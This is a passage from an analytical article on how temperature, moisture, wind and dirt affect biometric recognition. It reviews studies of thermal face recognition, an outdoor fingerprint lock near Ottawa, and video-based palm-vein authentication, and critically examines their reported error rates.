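| Cheek | 0.25 | 34.8 | 32.3 | −2.5 | 0.0 |
| Tip of the nose | 0.40 | 33.4 | 29.4 | −4.0 | −1.5 |

Subtracting each picture's average temperature corrects the cheek's temperature but leaves the eye corner too warm and the nose too cold, so a recognition system that compares patterns of warm and cool areas would still detect a different pattern.

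The body's reactions add to this. In the cold, blood vessels near the surface narrow, which reduces w and cools the skin further. In hot air they widen, and the pattern fades because all parts of the face approach the temperature of the blood. Wind raises h by blowing away the thin layer of warm air next to the skin. Doubling h would cool the cheek in the example from 32.3 to 29.4 °C at the same air temperature. Exertion generates heat in the muscles and sends more warm blood to the skin, until sweat starts to cool it.

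Measurements confirm that the changes are uneven. In *A Study on Personal Identification Using Face Temperature*, a doctoral thesis from Japan, Ukai (2023) measured the temperature of 15 parts of the face in eight people at six air temperatures from 18 to 28 °C. The tip of the nose varied most in every person, with a standard deviation of 1.0 to 2.8 °C, compared with 0.2 to 0.9 °C for the whites of the eyes. The nose has many direct links between small arteries and veins, which nerves open and close, so it also responds to stress, and air temperature alone is not enough to predict the facial temperature pattern. One volunteer's nose was so cold at 23 °C that the average temperature of the face dipped, although the room was warmer than in the previous recording. Ukai suspects a psychological cause.

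### Yoshitomi's experiment

The clearest evidence that air temperature affects recognition comes from *Face identification using thermal image processing* (Yoshitomi, Miyaura and colleagues, 1997). According to Ghiass and colleagues, the team tested their recognition method at room temperatures from about 12 to 29 °C. When the training and test images came from the same room temperature, the method recognised more than 92 per cent of faces. At the largest difference, 17 °C, it recognised 60 per cent, which means the share of errors rose at least fivefold.

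The method predates deep learning. It located the face and then combined three descriptions of it: a histogram, which counts the pixels at each brightness, the average brightness of small areas, and the geometry of the face. A small neural network classified the first two, and a separate classifier used the geometry. Brightness in a thermal image represents temperature, so a colder face shifts the whole histogram and all the local averages, even if its shape stays the same. A current network might be much less sensitive to this shift, particularly if its training images covered many temperatures.

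Ghiass and colleagues do not report how many people took part or the accuracy at smaller temperature differences. The two figures show a large effect for one old method, but without the intermediate results it is unclear whether accuracy fell steadily or only in the coldest room. The test did not cover changes in pose or expression.

### Rescaling the temperatures

The simplest correction rescales each image so that its coldest point becomes 0 and its warmest 255. In the model above, this fully corrects for air temperature as long as blood flow and wind stay the same. Every part of the face is then colder than the blood by an amount proportional to T_blood − T_air, so the cheek in the example lies halfway between the nose and the eye corner at both air temperatures. But if the cold also narrowed the vessels in the nose and cut its blood supply to a third, the nose would cool to 24.3 °C and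 the cheek would lie at 74 per cent of the range instead of 50.

Ukai combined rescaling with a second step that keeps only the hottest 5 per cent of pixels. These lie mainly around the inner corners of the eyes and beside the nose, where the temperature is most stable. In a test with nine adults at six room temperatures from 18 to 28 °C, the method identified the right person in 87.0 per cent of 54 searches.

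This result is better than Yoshitomi's 60 per cent, but the test was easier. The temperature range was 10 degrees instead of 17, and each person's enrolled image was the median of five pictures taken at the other five temperatures. The enrolled image therefore included pictures taken in both warmer and cooler air than the probe, except when the probe came from one end of the range. Few operators could enrol people at five different temperatures. The result is also imprecise, with a standard error of about 11 percentage points if each person's searches all succeed or fail together.

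In a later experiment with smaller images, the method identified 68.8 per cent of probes from the hottest pixels alone when eight people were enrolled, and 60.4 per cent when 50 were. Adding the areas that differ most between people raised these figures to 79.2 and 77.1 per cent. Ukai used preliminary experiments to choose how many pixels to keep, and if those experiments used the same images, the reported figures are somewhat too high.

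Another version used only areas around the eyes and nose whose temperature barely changed with room temperature, and identified 27 out of 30 probe images (90.0 per cent). However, Ukai tested it on only five of the eight volunteers, because the other three had no sufficiently stable area. Counting their 18 images as failures would reduce the rate to 27 out of 48, or 56 per cent.

Ukai also tested wind and stress. In the wind test, eight people sat in front of a household fan blowing at 3.5 to 4 metres per second, and the hot-pixel method compared pictures taken after 30 and 60 seconds with ones taken just before. It identified 75.0 per cent of the 16 probes. In the stress test, people held ice in both hands for a minute, and the method identified 83.3 per cent of 24 probes from twelve other recordings. Ukai concludes that the method does not depend on wind or stress, because the hot areas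 changed little in shape. This conclusion seems too generous, since the method failed in a quarter of the wind-test searches, among only eight people and within about a minute of enrolment. There was no comparison in still air, so it is unknown how many of these errors the wind caused.

### Blood flow and vessel patterns

A more ambitious correction converts the temperature image into a map of blood flow. Ghiass and colleagues describe a model by Wu and colleagues that does this from assumptions about the temperatures of deep tissue, skin and air. In the simplified model above, the calculation would be

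w = h (T_skin − T_air) ÷ (T_blood − T_skin).

If the air cools and the blood supply stays the same, this formula gives the same w, so it removes the effect of uneven passive cooling. Because w measures blood supply, a face with narrowed vessels still gives a different map. The formula also magnifies small errors where the skin is nearly as warm as the blood. At the eye corner in air at 28 °C, reading the skin temperature 0.3 °C too high would raise the calculated w by more than half.

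Wu and colleagues later found that combining two image transforms to describe the blood-flow image gave better recognition than using either transform alone. They also showed that a simpler flow model worked about as well as the original. These comparisons help in choosing a version of the method, but Ghiass and colleagues' account of them includes no accuracy figures for different air temperatures.

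Vessel-pattern methods instead use the warm lines that blood vessels leave on the skin. Buddharaju and colleagues extracted these lines and compared their branching points, much as a fingerprint system does. Ghiass and colleagues report a rank-1 accuracy of about 86 per cent and an EER of about 18 per cent when the training images covered several poses. They attribute most errors to head rotation, which distorts the pattern. That test examined pose, so it provides little evidence that the lines persist when the temperature changes.

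The vessels stay in place, but their visibility depends on how much warmer they are than the surrounding skin, which changes with blood flow. Weidlich (2021), in *Thermal Infrared Face Recognition*, reviews work on these patterns and lists exercise, health and room temperature among the reasons they vary from day to day. He recommends building each person's template from several recordings and keeping only the features that recur. This is sensible because the extracted patterns are less permanent than the vessels. Ghiass and colleagues add that no published work on these methods had shown that the extracted lines are blood vessels.

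### Collections that record the air temperature

Testing these corrections properly requires images of the same people at several known temperatures. Among the data sets used for methods that compare whole thermal images, Ghiass and colleagues knew of none in 2014 that showed the same person at different air temperatures. *Illumination-invariant face recognition from a single image across extreme pose* (2013) describes a collection in which some people were recorded again after exposure to different outside temperatures, where possible.

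Charlotte-ThermalFace comes closer to what is needed. It contains more than 10,000 images labelled with air temperature, humidity, air speed, distance and how warm the person felt (Ashrafi, Azarbayjania and Tabkhi, 2022, *A Novel Fully Annotated Thermal Infrared Face Dataset*). The air temperature ranged from 20.5 to 26.5 °C, according to Ashrafi's dissertation on thermal comfort in buildings. The camera recorded each person in at least four thermal conditions, at ten distances from 1 to 6.6 metres. The files keep the temperature of every pixel, which many other collections lose when they convert images to ordinary picture formats.

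The collection has only ten subjects, however, and its range of six degrees is about a third of Yoshitomi's. Even if a network recognised all ten people at every temperature, its failure rate in the population could still be as high as about a quarter, at the 95 per cent confidence limit. The data are more useful for measuring how far a person's embedding moves when the room warms by a few degrees. Ashrafi and colleagues designed the collection mainly for other purposes, and their preliminary analysis examines how thermal conditions affect the images.

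Most other collections avoid the problem because the room was kept at a steady temperature. This was done for VTF900 to limit interference with the thermal images, and *TFD68*, with 137 people, also comes from a temperature-controlled laboratory. Ashrafi reports that the room used for KTFE, a collection for studying emotions, was kept between 24 and 26 °C. In some collections, the temperature varied but was not recorded.

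In *Extend Thermal Infrared Face (ETIF)*, Yan describes a dataset that covers several periods with clearly different air temperatures. Yan selected 5,000 images from each period but reports no recognition accuracy. To remove false face detections, Yan also discarded readings far from the average face temperature of people recorded at about the same time. This rule could also remove real faces that were unusually cold, such as those of people who had just come in from outside, and these faces are the hardest to recognize.

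No one appears to have published accuracy figures for modern networks at a series of known air temperatures. The temperature coefficients from BRIAR cannot replace them because they come from ordinary cameras. Many recent systems, unlike Yoshitomi's, match thermal probes to ordinary photographs. For these systems, the air temperature at enrolment hardly matters, but it does matter whether the network's training images included faces as cold or warm as the probe.

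### Why an outdoor collection does not isolate temperature

*A Synthesis-Based Approach for Thermal-to-Visible Face Verification* (Peri, Gleason and colleagues, 2021) describes MILAB-VTF(B), a thermal face dataset of 400 people recorded over five weeks from February 2021. The recordings were made indoors at 1.5 metres and outdoors at 100, 200, 300 and 400 metres, in natural sun, cloud and wind. The paper's system turns a thermal image into an artificial visible-light photograph and compares it with the gallery. Across all combinations of pose and location, it reached an average TAR of 8.0 per cent at an FAR of 1 per cent, compared with 77.2 per cent on the indoor collection ARL-VTF.

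For frontal faces, the TARs at the same FAR were:

| Gallery photographs | Thermal probes from indoors (%) | Thermal probes from outdoors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Indoors | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Outdoors | 12.4 | 12.7 |

With indoor gallery photographs, the TAR was 4.4 percentage points lower for outdoor probes than for indoor ones. Cold skin could be part of the reason, but the outdoor probes were also taken from at least 100 metres away with a different thermal camera, and turbulence, sunlight and wind differed too. The effect of temperature therefore cannot be separated from the effects of these other conditions. The difference is also uncertain, because the test covered only 80 people and each TAR has a standard error of about 4 points.

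Peri and colleagues attribute the poor overall results mainly to turbulence and other effects of long distance, but these effects cannot directly explain a TAR of only 17.1 per cent for indoor probes at 1.5 metres. Training on blurred outdoor images may have made the system worse at indoor ones as well. Inaccurate alignment may also have contributed, because the thermal and ordinary videos were not synchronised and software had to pair their frames afterwards. Because accuracy was already so low indoors, any further loss from cold would be hard to detect in this collection.

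Comparing only the outdoor recordings would remove the change of camera, but sun and wind would still vary with the air temperature. Time spent outside also matters, because skin takes a while to cool. A test that isolated temperature would film the same people with one camera at one distance, in a room set to a series of temperatures, and record how long they had been there before each picture.

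## A fingerprint lock outdoors through Canadian winters

Cold air can also interfere with fingerprint recognition by changing the surface of the skin. Most fingerprint software compares minutiae, the points where a ridge of skin ends or splits. An optical sensor photographs the finger through a transparent plate, and the ridges stand out where they touch it. A capacitive sensor is a silicon chip that measures its electrical interaction with the skin, which differs between ridges and the valleys between them.

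Cold should weaken the prints read by both optical and capacitive sensors. It stiffens the skin and reduces its blood supply, so the ridges press less evenly against an optical sensor's plate. It also dries the skin, which raises the electrical resistance at a capacitive sensor. *Security in biometric systems* (2020) puts a finger's resistance at about 200,000 ohms normally, several million on a cold day and a few thousand on a hot one. Stewart, Estevao and Adler, in *Fingerprint recognition performance in rugged outdoors and cold weather conditions*, tested whether cold weakens prints in practice, using an outdoor door lock near Ottawa, Canada.

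### The lock at an explosives depot

The main site was a distribution centre of the explosives company Orica, where nine people used the lock from August 2007. A second site with four users joined in December 2008, and the analysis runs to May 2009. Temperatures ranged from −35 to 30 °C over the test period. Orica, which employed Stewart, wanted to use the results in adding biometrics to the units that set off electronic detonators, a plan described in *Fingerprint Verification For Control Of Electronic Blast Initiation* (Stewart, Youmaran and Adler, 2007).

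The team used a capacitive sensor for one year and an optical sensor for another. Both sensors' electronics were rated only for 0 to 70 °C, so each sensor sat in a sealed, insulated box with a 13-watt heater and a thermal switch set to 10 °C. On the coldest days, the sensor felt slightly warmer than the air.

Users presented only a finger, with no card or number. The software compared it with every enrolled print and opened the door if any score passed a threshold set for an FAR of one in 10,000. The team saved every print, filmed users' hands at the main site and took hourly temperature and humidity readings from the nearest weather stations.

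### Reject rate and temperature

For the optical sensor, rejections were slightly more common in the cold, as expected. The correlation between temperature and the reject rate was −0.101, where 0 means no linear relation and −1 a perfect inverse one, so temperature accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation (0.101²). Image quality also barely changed with temperature or humidity. The team measured it with NFIQ, a NIST program that grades prints from 1 (very good) to 5 (very poor), and these grades did predict which prints the lock accepted. Stewart and colleagues wrote in their conference slides that the result surprised them, since anecdotal evidence had suggested that cold made a difference.

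A weak correlation can still hide a substantial effect, because it describes how closely the data follow a line and not how steep the line is. The slope is

change in reject rate per degree = r × s(reject) ÷ s(temperature),

where r is the correlation and each s is a standard deviation. Suppose that temperature has a standard deviation of 10 degrees. If each data point is a single attempt and 20 per cent of attempts end in rejection, s(reject) is √(0.2 × 0.8), or 0.4. Cooling by 30 degrees would then add 12 percentage points to the reject rate. If each data point is instead an average over many attempts, and these averages have a standard deviation of 5 points, the same cooling would add only 1.5 points.

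Stewart and colleagues do not say which kind of data point they used, and they give no confidence interval. The steady image quality makes the smaller effect more likely, because a large rise in unreadable prints should have lowered the grades. But the quality averages stop at about −22 °C, so they are weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that performance does not depend on temperature down to −30 °C. The paper has no such analysis for the capacitive sensor, so it does not test the expected effect of high skin resistance.

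### Accepted, rejected and failed attempts

Over the whole study, the lock accepted 66.4 per cent of attempts and rejected 20.0 per cent, and 15.5 per cent were failures to acquire. These figures add up to 101.9 per cent, which Stewart and colleagues do not explain. The failure rate may have been calculated as a share of completed images instead of all attempts. If the first two figures are shares of all attempts, the remaining 13.6 per cent were failures, and dividing that by the 86.4 per cent that produced an image gives 15.7 per cent, close to the published 15.5.

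The 20.0 per cent is not a false reject rate, because nobody verified who had presented which finger. Some users forgot which finger they had enrolled, and one tried four fingers within 83 seconds, but rejecting an unenrolled finger is correct. Other rejected prints came from fingers that were wet or dirty, moved, were badly placed on the sensor or pressed too hard. Most failures to acquire happened because people lifted the finger before the one-second scan had finished. Such mistakes happen in any weather, so the rejections they cause make any effect of cold harder to detect.

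A much larger American trial had a similar gap in its records. The pilot tested biometric card readers for port workers at 17 sites from 2008 to 2011. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed it in *Transportation Worker Identification Credential* (2013). The office reported that the installed readers could not record the reasons for errors, and that officials could not determine whether cards, readers or users had caused the problems.

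An acceptance rate of two in three is less troublesome at a door than it sounds, because people can try again. If attempts were independent, 96 per cent of users would get in within three tries. The users at Orica were broadly satisfied, but their most common complaint was that the lock sometimes didn't work. They found taking off a glove about as inconvenient as using a key.

### Broken sensors and sunlit fingerprints

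The weather affected the equipment more than the matching. Two capacitive sensors failed on winter days at about −25 °C, although the manufacturer rated the sensor surface to −30 °C. Condensation had shorted one sensor's circuit board, and the team found no visible fault in the other. A failed sensor records no prints, so the reject rate can stay steady at all temperatures even if the lock is out of order on the coldest days.

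Testers need to count these breakdowns separately. ISO/IEC's *Evaluation methodology for environmental influence in biometric system performance* (2015) explains how to compare a system's performance with a baseline when the environment changes. It excludes hardware damage such as corrosion or breakage, so a lock could do well in such a test even if its sensor had to be replaced every winter.

Condensation also collected under the optical sensor's window on a wet, snowy January day, until the team added a fan in front of the heater. Raindrops on the window sometimes triggered a scan. The software correctly rejected these scans, but each one added a false entry to the log. In summer, the capacitive sensor became too hot to touch in direct sun, while the optical one stayed usable. About once a week, at any temperature, the sensors lost their connection to the computer, and the computer often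 needed a restart.

The most serious fault was a false accept with no finger on the sensor. A finger leaves a thin film of oil on the window in the pattern of its ridges. The scanner normally doesn't register this film, but direct sunlight lit up the pattern and the camera recorded it as a print. The software sometimes matched it to an enrolled print, because the pattern belonged to the previous user, and the lock treated the match as a valid entry.

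A stricter threshold would offer little protection against this fault, because the software was comparing two prints of the same finger. Shading the window would help, and so would asking for a card, because the old print would then be useless without its owner's card. The published acceptance rate does not measure how often the fault occurred, because the team removed the images of sunlit prints and condensation before calculating the rates.

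Liveness detection, which checks that a print comes from a living finger, could in principle also have stopped it. Stewart and colleagues report that liveness detection worked poorly on the optical sensor, especially in winter. *The effect of environmental conditions and novel spoofing methods on fingerprint anti-spoofing* (Yambay, Schuckers and colleagues, 2010) reports a similar weakness with three other scanners. Under ordinary conditions, the software distinguished live fingers from fakes with average EERs of 3.5, 5.9 and 5.8 per cent. Adding prints taken in cold, heat and high humidity, which were missing from the training data, raised the EERs to 14.5, 55.6 and 36.6 per cent, the second of which is worse than guessing. Retraining with such prints and with new kinds of fake lowered them to 4.0, 9.6 and 11.4 per cent. Cold may therefore weaken a lock's defence against fakes even where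 it leaves matching almost unchanged.

### Cold air without cold fingers

The Ottawa test measured air temperature but not skin temperature. Users who had just taken off a glove may have had warm fingertips, and because the box was heated, they did not touch a sensor at −25 °C. The result therefore applies to a heated lock used by people with gloves. It provides little evidence about an unheated sensor or about someone who has worked outside bare-handed for an hour.

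Thirteen users are also too few to reveal a problem that affects only some people. If cold made the prints of one person in five unreadable, a random group of 13 would have a 5 per cent chance of containing no affected users.

Enrolment probably also made the task easier, because users enrolled on the lock itself and the software compared prints from the same sensor. If a company enrolled its staff at an indoor office, the two prints would come from different sensors and different climates. *Skin and Environmental Temperature Effects on Fingerprint Image Quality*, a poster by Morton, Sickler and Elliott from Purdue University in the United States, describes a planned test of the change in climate but gives no results. At least 30 people would enrol at room temperature and then verify outdoors at between −18 and −1 °C, with measurements of skin temperature and moisture.

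### Skin temperature and moisture in the laboratory

A later Purdue study, *Investigating The Relationship Between Fingerprint Image Quality and Skin Characteristics* by Blomeke, Modi and Elliott, took prints from 190 adults on nine sensors and measured the finger's moisture, oiliness, elasticity and temperature before each sensor was used. Across 1,693 images, image quality had practically no correlation with moisture (0.006) or skin temperature (−0.008). The type of sensor had a far larger effect, accounting for about 39 per cent of the variation in quality.

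The correlation may be near zero because the volunteers' skin varied too little, as the researchers measured fingers as they were and did not chill or dry them. Blomeke and colleagues conclude that the relationship is not linear, which could be the case if very dry and very wet fingers both gave poor images and those in between gave good ones. Such a curve seems less likely because their analysis of variance, which treated each moisture level as a separate class and could in principle have detected it, showed no significant effect. The study measured only image quality, so it provides no error rates.

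Deliberately changing the moisture has a clear effect. In Grosz, Engelsma and Jain (2020), in *White-Box Evaluation of Fingerprint Recognition Systems*, 20 students wiped their fingers with a paper towel to dry them or applied lotion to wet them. Two commercial matchers compared the resulting optical prints with normal ones at an FAR of 0.1 per cent:

| Condition | False rejects, matcher A (%) | False rejects, matcher B (%) |
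|---|---|---|
| Dry finger | 9.5 | 8.1 |
| Wet finger | 12.1 | 9.9 |
| Low pressure | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| High pressure | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Bright light | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darkness | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Poor contact between a dry finger and the plate breaks up the ridges in the image, and the software wrongly detects the breaks as minutiae. Moisture merges neighbouring ridges, so whole blocks of minutiae disappear. The error rates are only approximate for freshly dried or moistened fingers, because Grosz and colleagues enlarged the test set with older images that a classifier had labelled as looking dry, wet or otherwise abnormal.

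These results make dry winter skin a plausible problem for optical sensors, but drying a finger with a paper towel does not stiffen the skin or reduce its blood supply as cold does. On the capacitive reader, which 11 of the students used, drying the finger caused no significant loss of image quality. This is weak evidence against the idea that dry skin affects capacitive sensors especially badly. The zeros for bright light do not rule out the fault seen near Ottawa, where the false accepts happened with no finger on the sensor. Grosz and colleagues shone 50,000 lux, about as bright as daylight, on sensors with a finger in place.

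Choosing a sensor for wet weather can make dry fingers harder to read. Dusio, Olsen and Busch (2015), in *Fingerprint skin moisture impact on biometric performance*, tested five optical sensors on 33 people and found that those that worked well with excess moisture did worse than the others on dry fingers. *A Catalog of User Authentication Patterns* (2026) lists wet, dirty and injured fingers among the conditions that can reduce accuracy.

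### Enrolling in one climate and verifying in another

In *Impact Of Environmental Conditions On Fingerprint Systems Performance*, Wone, Di Manno and colleagues (2021) examined the mismatch that the Purdue poster proposed to study. Wone and Di Manno work for Fime, a company that tests authentication products, and they describe the experiment in *Q&A* (Di Manno and Wone, 2021), an interview on Fime's website. Seventeen volunteers gave more than 1,000 prints in climate chambers, at every combination of two temperatures and three humidity levels. Three matching programs from other companies compared the prints.

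All three programs performed better in drier air, and all did best when the climate was the same at enrolment and verification. A change of climate altered the results of two programs by less than 1 per cent and those of the third by 24 per cent. In the interview, Wone does not give the temperatures or say what the percentages measure. If 24 per cent means percentage points of false rejects, the third program would reject roughly one more genuine user in four, but if it is a relative change, a false reject rate of 2 per cent might only have risen to 2.5 per cent.

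Fime has a commercial interest in the subject. In the interview, Di Manno recommends that certification schemes include tests of this kind and that manufacturers use them to improve their products. Fime's *The impact of environmental conditions on biometric authentication*, a web page promoting the paper, is aimed at the same customers. A large effect would help sell such tests, so a laboratory that doesn't sell them should confirm the 24 per cent figure. The small effect on the other two programs is easier to believe because it weakens the case for testing every product. It also agrees with the Ottawa result, but the lock there ran only one matching program, and another might have performed worse in winter.

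## Palm veins on warm, wet and dirty hands

Veins lie beneath the skin, so a vein reader does not need the surface ridges that a fingerprint sensor records. But light still has to pass through the skin in both directions, and temperature changes the veins themselves. Fujitsu, which makes palm-vein scanners, reports a false accept rate of 0.00008 per cent and a false reject rate of 0.01 per cent. Salazar-Jurado, Hernández-García and colleagues (2022) note in *Towards the Generation of Synthetic Images of Palm Vein Patterns* that the company keeps its database of 75,000 people private, so outside researchers cannot reproduce the test. The public collections they list each cover 300 people or fewer.

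### How near-infrared light shows veins

Veins appear as dark lines in a near-infrared picture because haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, absorbs near-infrared light more strongly than the surrounding tissue. Salazar-Jurado and colleagues give the useful range as 720 to 950 nanometres. Up to about 760 nanometres, the oxygen-poor haemoglobin in veins absorbs most strongly. At 790 nanometres, haemoglobin absorbs equally with or without oxygen, so arteries can show up too.

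The light reaches a depth of 0.5 to 5 millimetres, so a reader records only the veins near the surface. *Vein Pattern Locating Technology for Cannulation*, a review of devices that help medical staff find veins, also gives a depth of about 5 millimetres. Nine of the 21 prototypes it covers use light with a wavelength of 850 nanometres.

Most palm readers have the lamp and the camera on the same side of the hand. Shining light through a palm requires a much stronger lamp. Too little light doesn't penetrate the skin, and too much reduces the contrast of the veins.

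A simple model shows how warmth affects that contrast. If scattering is ignored,

contrast = 1 − exp(−(μ_vein − μ_tissue) × d),

where each μ is the share of light absorbed per millimetre, for thin layers, and d is the thickness of vein that the light crosses. Suppose that the two values of μ differ by 0.3. A vein 2.3 millimetres thick then has a contrast of 0.50, and widening it to 3.2 millimetres raises the contrast to 0.62. But warmth also brings more blood into the small vessels around the vein, which raises μ_tissue. If this cut the difference to 0.2, the wider vein would have a contrast of only 0.47. Warmth can therefore make veins easier or harder to see, and it changes their width in either case.

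Shourav, Choi and Kim (2021), in *Visualization of superficial vein dynamics in dorsal hand by near-infrared imaging*, measured how much the veins on the backs of ten young men's hands widened when warmed by an infrared lamp for ten minutes. In a room at 19 °C, the average vein widened from 2.29 to 3.19 millimetres (39 per cent) and was almost back to its original width five minutes after the lamp went off. At 25 °C, the veins were already 3.08 millimetres wide before heating and widened by only about 9 per cent, which was not statistically significant. Being in a room six degrees warmer thus widened the veins nearly as much as the lamp did at 19 °C.

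Warming the whole body seems to have a similar effect. In *Revealing Maximal Diameter of Upper Limb Superficial Vein* (2016), Irfan, Ooi and colleagues wrapped 13 volunteers in a warming blanket and measured their arm veins by ultrasound. A vein near the wrist widened from 2.8 to 3.4 millimetres, and two veins near the elbow each widened by 0.4 millimetres. However, one clinician took all the measurements at 26 °C and another took all those at 43 °C, so part of the difference may come from how they measured. Neither experiment tested recognition.

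### The same palms on four surfaces

In *Video-Based Palm-Vein Authentication under Challenging Conditions*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) at Columbia University measure the effect on recognition. Their dataset, CUP, contains 5,049 two-second clips from 109 people. Volunteers held a palm above a camera and three 850-nanometre lamps, turned it up to about 60 degrees away from the camera, and moved it between 5 and 30 centimetres away. They did this with the palm clean, warmed above 38.5 °C with a heat pad, sprayed with water, and lightly soiled.

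The main test trains on 106 left palms and tests on 104 right ones. The gallery holds one clip of each test palm, taken under favourable conditions, and the other 2,569 test clips serve as probes. Yan and colleagues ran 21 recognisers, including networks designed for veins, general image networks, video networks and methods for recognising faces in video. All of them had first trained on public collections of palm veins and then on CUP clips from all four surfaces. These are the EERs, in per cent, for the average and for six of the recognisers:

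| Recogniser | Clean | Warm | Wet | Dirty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 21 | 4.11 | 8.32 | 6.88 | 17.35 |
| RSNet | 3.33 | 7.73 | 5.67 | 16.50 |
| TSN-R18 | 1.99 | 4.08 | 3.85 | 17.14 |
| R(2+1)D-18 | 1.11 | 4.27 | 3.00 | 14.27 |
| MViTv2-S | 4.36 | 8.34 | 7.48 | 13.08 |
| CAFace | 1.47 | 3.37 | 2.09 | 12.79 |
| NAN | 1.63 | 3.37 | 2.53 | 11.93 |

Dirt roughly quadrupled the average error and warmth doubled it. All 21 recognisers made more errors on warm palms than on wet ones. In practice, people can see water or soil on a hand and wipe it off, but they may not notice that warmth is causing the errors.

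At an FAR of 1 per cent, RSNet, a network designed for palm veins, had a TAR of 94.4 per cent on clean palms, 82.8 on warm, 85.9 on wet and 52.6 on dirty ones. It would therefore reject nearly half of genuine attempts with a dirty hand. These figures use a separate threshold for each condition.

A test on clean palms would also have been a poor way to choose a recogniser for dirty ones. Of the 21 recognisers, TSN-R18 had the fifth-lowest EER on clean palms but the 13th-lowest on dirty ones, while MViTv2-S moved from 13th to third.

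The published errors exclude the clips the team rejected. Software screened the clips for problems such as shadow and distortion, then people reviewed them. This process removed every clip of eight palms. The remaining clips are split almost evenly among the surfaces, including 1,288 clean and 1,276 dirty, so the screening probably didn't remove many more dirty clips than clean ones.

### Training on all four surfaces

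To test how much the training data mattered, Yan and colleagues trained four of the recognisers twice, once on clean palms alone and once on all four surfaces. The mixed training lowered the EER on every degraded surface. It most helped NAN and CAFace, which combine several frames of a clip. Their EERs stayed below 3.4 per cent on clean, warm and wet palms after mixed training. When trained only on clean palms, they deteriorated more sharply on dirty palms than the two networks that use single images.

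Mixed training did not solve the problem of dirt. The lowest EER on dirty palms was NAN's 11.93 per cent, about seven times its error on clean ones. Soil hides part of the vein pattern, and training cannot recover veins that are missing from the image. It can only teach a network to rely less on the affected areas.

The mixed training set was also roughly four times as large as the clean one, because only about a quarter of the clips show clean palms. Some of the improvement may come from the extra data, a problem that also arises when researchers fine-tune face networks on surveillance images. Training one model on clean clips and another on the same number of mixed clips would separate the effect of more data from the effect of varied hand conditions.

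### Averaging frames and matching regions

To use more of the information in each clip, Yan and colleagues designed a method that takes eight frames spread evenly over the two seconds. A network divides each frame into a 7 by 7 grid and describes each region with a list of numbers. The method then averages these descriptions over the eight frames. If errors in the frames were independent, averaging would reduce them by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. But soil stays in place for the whole clip, so averaging removes little of its effect.

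Evenly spaced frames work better than consecutive ones because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. In a version of the finished system, eight evenly spaced frames gave an average EER of 3.29 per cent over the four surfaces, compared with 4.07 per cent for the first eight frames. Using four evenly spaced frames worked as well as using eight.

The next step compares the palms region by region, using optimal transport. This is a mathematical method for finding the cheapest way to move material from one set of places to another. Here the places are the 49 regions of the probe and the 49 regions of an enrolled palm. The cost of pairing enrolled region i with probe region j is

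M_ij = 1 − cosine similarity of the two regions.

The method then looks for the amounts Γ_ij that minimise

Σ Γ_ij M_ij − ε H(Γ),

where H is the entropy of the plan, which is higher when the amounts are spread over many pairs. The weight ε is 0.1. The entropy term makes the problem quick to solve by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of Γ. Each probe region must send out exactly 1/49 of the total. Enrolled regions receive different amounts, with more going to regions that differ strongly from the same region of other people's palms. The regional score is Σ Γ_ij (1 − M_ij), the average similarity of the paired regions.

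Finally, the method computes an ordinary cosine similarity from one embedding of the whole palm. For each probe, it rescales each score using its mean and standard deviation over the gallery, then adds the two, giving the whole-palm score half the weight of the regional score.

The table gives the EER, in per cent, after the team added each part. Every addition lowered the EER on every surface, except that the last one slightly raised it on wet palms.

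| Version | Clean | Warm | Wet | Dirty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-frame average, whole palm only | 2.00 | 4.25 | 3.41 | 16.80 |
| With region matching added | 0.55 | 3.38 | 2.07 | 12.14 |
| With more weight on distinctive regions | 0.52 | 3.04 | 1.78 | 12.03 |
| With extra training on single frames | 0.26 | 2.14 | 1.85 | 9.56 |

The extra training in the last row teaches the network to identify a palm from each frame alone as well as from the average. The full method had the lowest EER on every surface. On dirty palms, at an FAR of 1 per cent, it had a TAR of 71.9 per cent and so still rejected more than a quarter of genuine attempts. NAN's TAR was 61.1 per cent.

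Yan and colleagues explain that the transport shifts weight away from damaged regions. But their formula gives every probe region the same total weight, 1/49, so a dirty one cannot drop out of the comparison. A more likely explanation is that a dirty region resembles everyone's palm about equally. Suppose that 15 of the 49 regions are dirty and have a similarity of 0.2 to any enrolled palm. The other 34 have a similarity of 0.8 to the right palm and 0.3 to a wrong one. The right palm then scores 0.62 and the wrong one 0.27. The dirty regions add the same amount to both scores, so they narrow the gap without reversing it. In an embedding of the whole palm, by contrast, a few regions with extreme values can distort the entire description.

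Region matching also allows for a palm that has shifted or turned, since a probe region can pair with a neighbour of its usual counterpart. This may be its main benefit, because adding region matching cut the EER by 72 per cent on clean palms but only 28 per cent on dirty ones. It also lowered the EER on four public collections without surface dirt, in 15 of 16 combinations of collection and network.

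The method can improve existing recognisers without retraining them. For RSNet on dirty palms, averaging eight frames lowered the EER from 16.50 to 14.58 per cent, and adding region matching lowered it further to 11.62 per cent. But the rescaling needs the probe's scores against many enrolled people. A payment terminal with a central database can compute these scores, while a phone that stores only its owner's palm would need a substitute, such as a fixed set of strangers' palms.

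### Heat pads, cold hands and shared recordings

Fernandez-Saavedra, Sanchez-Reillo and colleagues, in *Environmental Testing Methodology in Biometrics*, recommend changing one environmental factor at a time and keeping the others at standard values, such as 23 ± 3 °C and 40 to 60 per cent humidity. They also recommend testing at least the lowest, middle and highest values in the system's operating range. CUP follows part of this advice, since volunteers made the same movements on every surface. But it has only two hand temperatures, normal and above 38.5 °C, so it cannot show whether errors rise steadily with warmth or only on very hot hands.

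A heat pad is also only a rough substitute for a hot day. It makes the palm warmer than blood, which air could do only if it were even hotter than the palm, and it leaves the rest of the body and the vein reader at room temperature. The size of the effect probably depends on room temperature too, since veins widened much less at 25 °C than at 19 °C in the experiment by Shourav and colleagues. The doubled error is therefore good evidence that warmth can harm recognition, but a poor estimate of how much worse recognition gets in summer.

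The team did not test cold hands. Cold had little measurable effect on the fingerprint lock near Ottawa, but it narrows veins, so it should change their pattern in the opposite direction from warmth. The results for warm palms cannot predict the error this would cause. The team also did not measure how much water or soil each palm received, and a different amount could give a very different error rate.

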